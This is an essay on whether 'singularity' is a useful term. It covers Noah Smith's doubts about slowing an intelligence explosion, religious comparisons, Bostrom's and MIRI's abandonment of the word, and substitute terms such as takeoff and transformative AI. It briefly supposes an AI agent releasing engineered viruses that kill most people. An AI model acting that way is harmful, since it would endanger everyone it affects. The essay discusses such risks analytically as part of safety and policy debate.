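In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Noah Smith complains that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on a sudden intelligence explosion like the ones in Vinge's novels. He is interested in whether one is near, but doubts that the answer should change what people do.

Smith's main reason is that people could do little about an explosion. If it starts when AI reaches a certain level of ability, slower progress only postpones it. Halving the pace might move the date from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it. Smith thinks a slowdown is possible, but he agrees with Vinge that competition rules out a halt. Safety researchers might keep up with steady progress, but he expects an explosion to leave them behind immediately.

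Smith also doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than the progress already under way, or even distinguishable from it. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and people don't count this as an explosion.

He has said elsewhere that he worries most about viruses designed by AI. In August, introducing Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, a guest post on his blog, he said there was a substantial chance that such viruses would kill most people on Earth within a decade or two. He thought it might be secondary whether a lone killer, a doomsday cult or an AI agent released them. This could happen without AI improving itself to godlike intelligence, so people who watch only for an intelligence explosion could miss the danger.

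Smith is right that severe harm doesn't require an explosion, but his argument that delay achieves little is weaker. In August he wrote that slowing AI down could conceivably allow time to improve security around biology laboratories. If that work takes four years, a five-year delay could be decisive. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research organisation, want the United States to prepare now for a possible slowdown, using measures that would cost little if the danger proves exaggerated.

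Smith also assumes that the threshold depends only on how capable AI is. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a runaway also depends on how strongly better AI speeds up research. If a rule required people to approve every large experiment, each improvement in AI would speed up research by less. An explosion might then be slower, or not happen at all.

His argument is a good example of all-or-nothing planning. He treats the explosion as one event that nobody can influence once AI is good enough, and concludes that people should spend their effort elsewhere. He allows that pacing might work if progress is steady.

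Smith describes many transitions in the economy. In each, a technology becomes worth adopting, and productivity in that line of work rises quickly and then stops rising. He cites research that found this pattern with electricity and computerised machinery, and says each invention creates "a whole bunch of little local Singularities". Whether people would experience these as separate events depends on how closely they follow one another. If a hundred occupations go through such a change over thirty years, about three do so each year, and displaced workers can move to other occupations. If one general AI model changes all hundred in two years, about one changes each week, and people would experience the changes as a single event.

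### The comparison with religion

A sudden event that ends history and lifts people into a better existence sounds like religious prophecy. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the writings of Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Both groups of writers feel trapped in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and believe that people will enter it in new and better bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, these bodies are machines or simulations.

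In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao (2021) calls human-level AI an "eschatological leap of faith". Eschatology is the part of theology concerned with the end of the world. Rao thinks believers in the singularity assume that the many modest claims they can defend will eventually add up to a grand claim that they can't. He also suspects that clever people overrate how much cleverness matters to the universe.

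The usual reply is that a forecast can resemble a religious belief and still be true. Fear of nuclear war also resembles the Book of Revelation, but nuclear missiles are real. We have to look at AI research itself to find out whether it will become a runaway process.

The comparison does give us a reason to discount enthusiasm. If people are drawn to stories of imminent transformation regardless of the evidence, we can't infer much from how many believe this one. Earlier prophecies of this kind have a terrible record, so we can reasonably ask for strong evidence. Rao's objection about modest claims also works without the religious comparison. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis and faster coding are each impressive, but someone still has to show that they lead to superintelligence.

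Part of the comparison can be tested. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, suggested that forecasters tend to place the singularity just before the end of their own expected lifetimes, in time to save them. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and did not find it. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. This suggests that hope of personal rescue did not drive most of the dates, but it does not show that the forecasters were reliable.

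### Why some researchers dropped the word

The religious overtones were one of Bostrom's reasons for avoiding the word. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he complained that people had used "singularity" confusedly in many senses, and that it had acquired an "almost millenarian" aura of technological utopia. Most of these meanings had nothing to do with his argument, so he chose more precise terms such as "intelligence explosion". He was arguing that superintelligence could be catastrophic, and a word that suggested paradise to many readers would have made his argument harder to follow.

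The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already dropped the word. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until it announced its new name in January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University had bought its conference, the Singularity Summit, the month before, and that the institute had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. It chose the new name after market research in which researchers said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The institute also thought the new name reflected its shift towards technical research.

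Its mission was still to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. The announcement did not include any claim that the old word was vague or the old idea mistaken, so it supports Bostrom's complaint only a little, through the worry about sounding partisan.

AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, says that people have used the word inconsistently and that it is "no longer in much use by the AI alignment community". One exception is Reed (2026), who used it in the title of *The Goodhart Singularity* while arguing that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. He challenged what he called almost the default story of AI progress, in which superintelligence follows soon after AI takes over AI research.

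The word "singularity" came back into the news in 2026 because company leaders used it. Musk had been using it all along, and Marcus found examples from as early as 2017. But the same industry tends to choose narrower words when it asks somebody to act. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter that asked the government to support tools for pacing "automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic backed the letter, and Altman said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Anthropic's safety policy also refers to dramatically accelerated progress. A company can check whether its research has accelerated, but it would have to define the singularity before it could make a rule about it.

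### What the substitutes specify

Writers who want a narrower term can choose "intelligence explosion", "takeoff" or "superintelligence". They can also use "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky used for AI that brings about a transition at least as important as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

| Term | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | The cause of rapid progress | The date, the calendar time it takes and the effects on society |
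| Takeoff | The passage to superintelligence and, with an adjective, its speed | The cause and the effects on society |
| Superintelligence | A level of ability | How it arises, how fast and what it does |
| Transformative AI | The size of the effect on society | The cause, the speed and whether AI surpasses people |

These terms describe different things, so some can apply without the others. If AI took over half of all office work in thirty years without ever surpassing human experts, it could be transformative without an intelligence explosion or a takeoff. If one laboratory's AI improved itself to superintelligence in a month and its makers then switched it off, that would be an intelligence explosion and a hard takeoff, but it would not be transformative.

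The terms used in place of "singularity" are ambiguous too. AISafety.info points out that Paul Christiano predicts a "slow takeoff", but his version is slow only at first and then becomes hyperbolic, and he thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely. Someone who hears only "slow takeoff" may expect decades of calm, which Christiano doesn't predict. A hard takeoff is usually attributed to AI improving itself, but Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvements by human engineers might produce a large enough leap before that starts.

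Even so, narrower terms make it easier to say which part of a claim has evidence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) separates automation from the explosion, treating the first as already happening and the second as something that might follow. The best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could complete only tasks that take experts seconds. GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete. Readers of "the singularity is near" can't tell whether the speaker has evidence for automation, the explosion or both.

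### The best case for keeping it

None of the four substitutes expresses Vinge's main claim, that progress after superhuman intelligence would be harder for people to understand than any progress before it. A takeoff could be fast and still easy to follow. Transformative AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and economists could still understand it. In a discussion on Kelly's newsletter, one commenter argued that the singularity had always been about whether new ways of organising things emerge and reorganise everything beneath them, rather than about speed. Someone agreed in reply that an "old fashioned" singularity was a phase transition, and that people had since confused it with the intelligence explosion that might bring it about.

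The word also covers more than AI. Vinge's biological route to superhuman minds, for example, could not count as "transformative AI". A word for the outcome that doesn't assume how people will reach it is useful. The word also connects a debate that runs from von Neumann to the present. Eden's claim that careful writers share a common core gives some support to treating that debate as one subject.

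The word's breadth lets people use evidence for one meaning to support another. Someone can point to faster research at Anthropic, announce the singularity, and leave listeners believing that machines have surpassed humanity. The word is therefore a poor choice in a forecast, a law or a survey, where people need to know what would meet the definition.

A speaker can test whether the word is needed by trying to replace it. Altman's announcement could become "AI progress is speeding up", which METR can measure. Musk's could become "superintelligence has arrived", which he also said, and which LeCun could dispute without discussing the comparison to black holes. But if someone means, as Vinge did, that people will soon be unable to follow what the most capable minds are doing, "singularity" is still the best word available, because none of the narrower terms covers that meaning.
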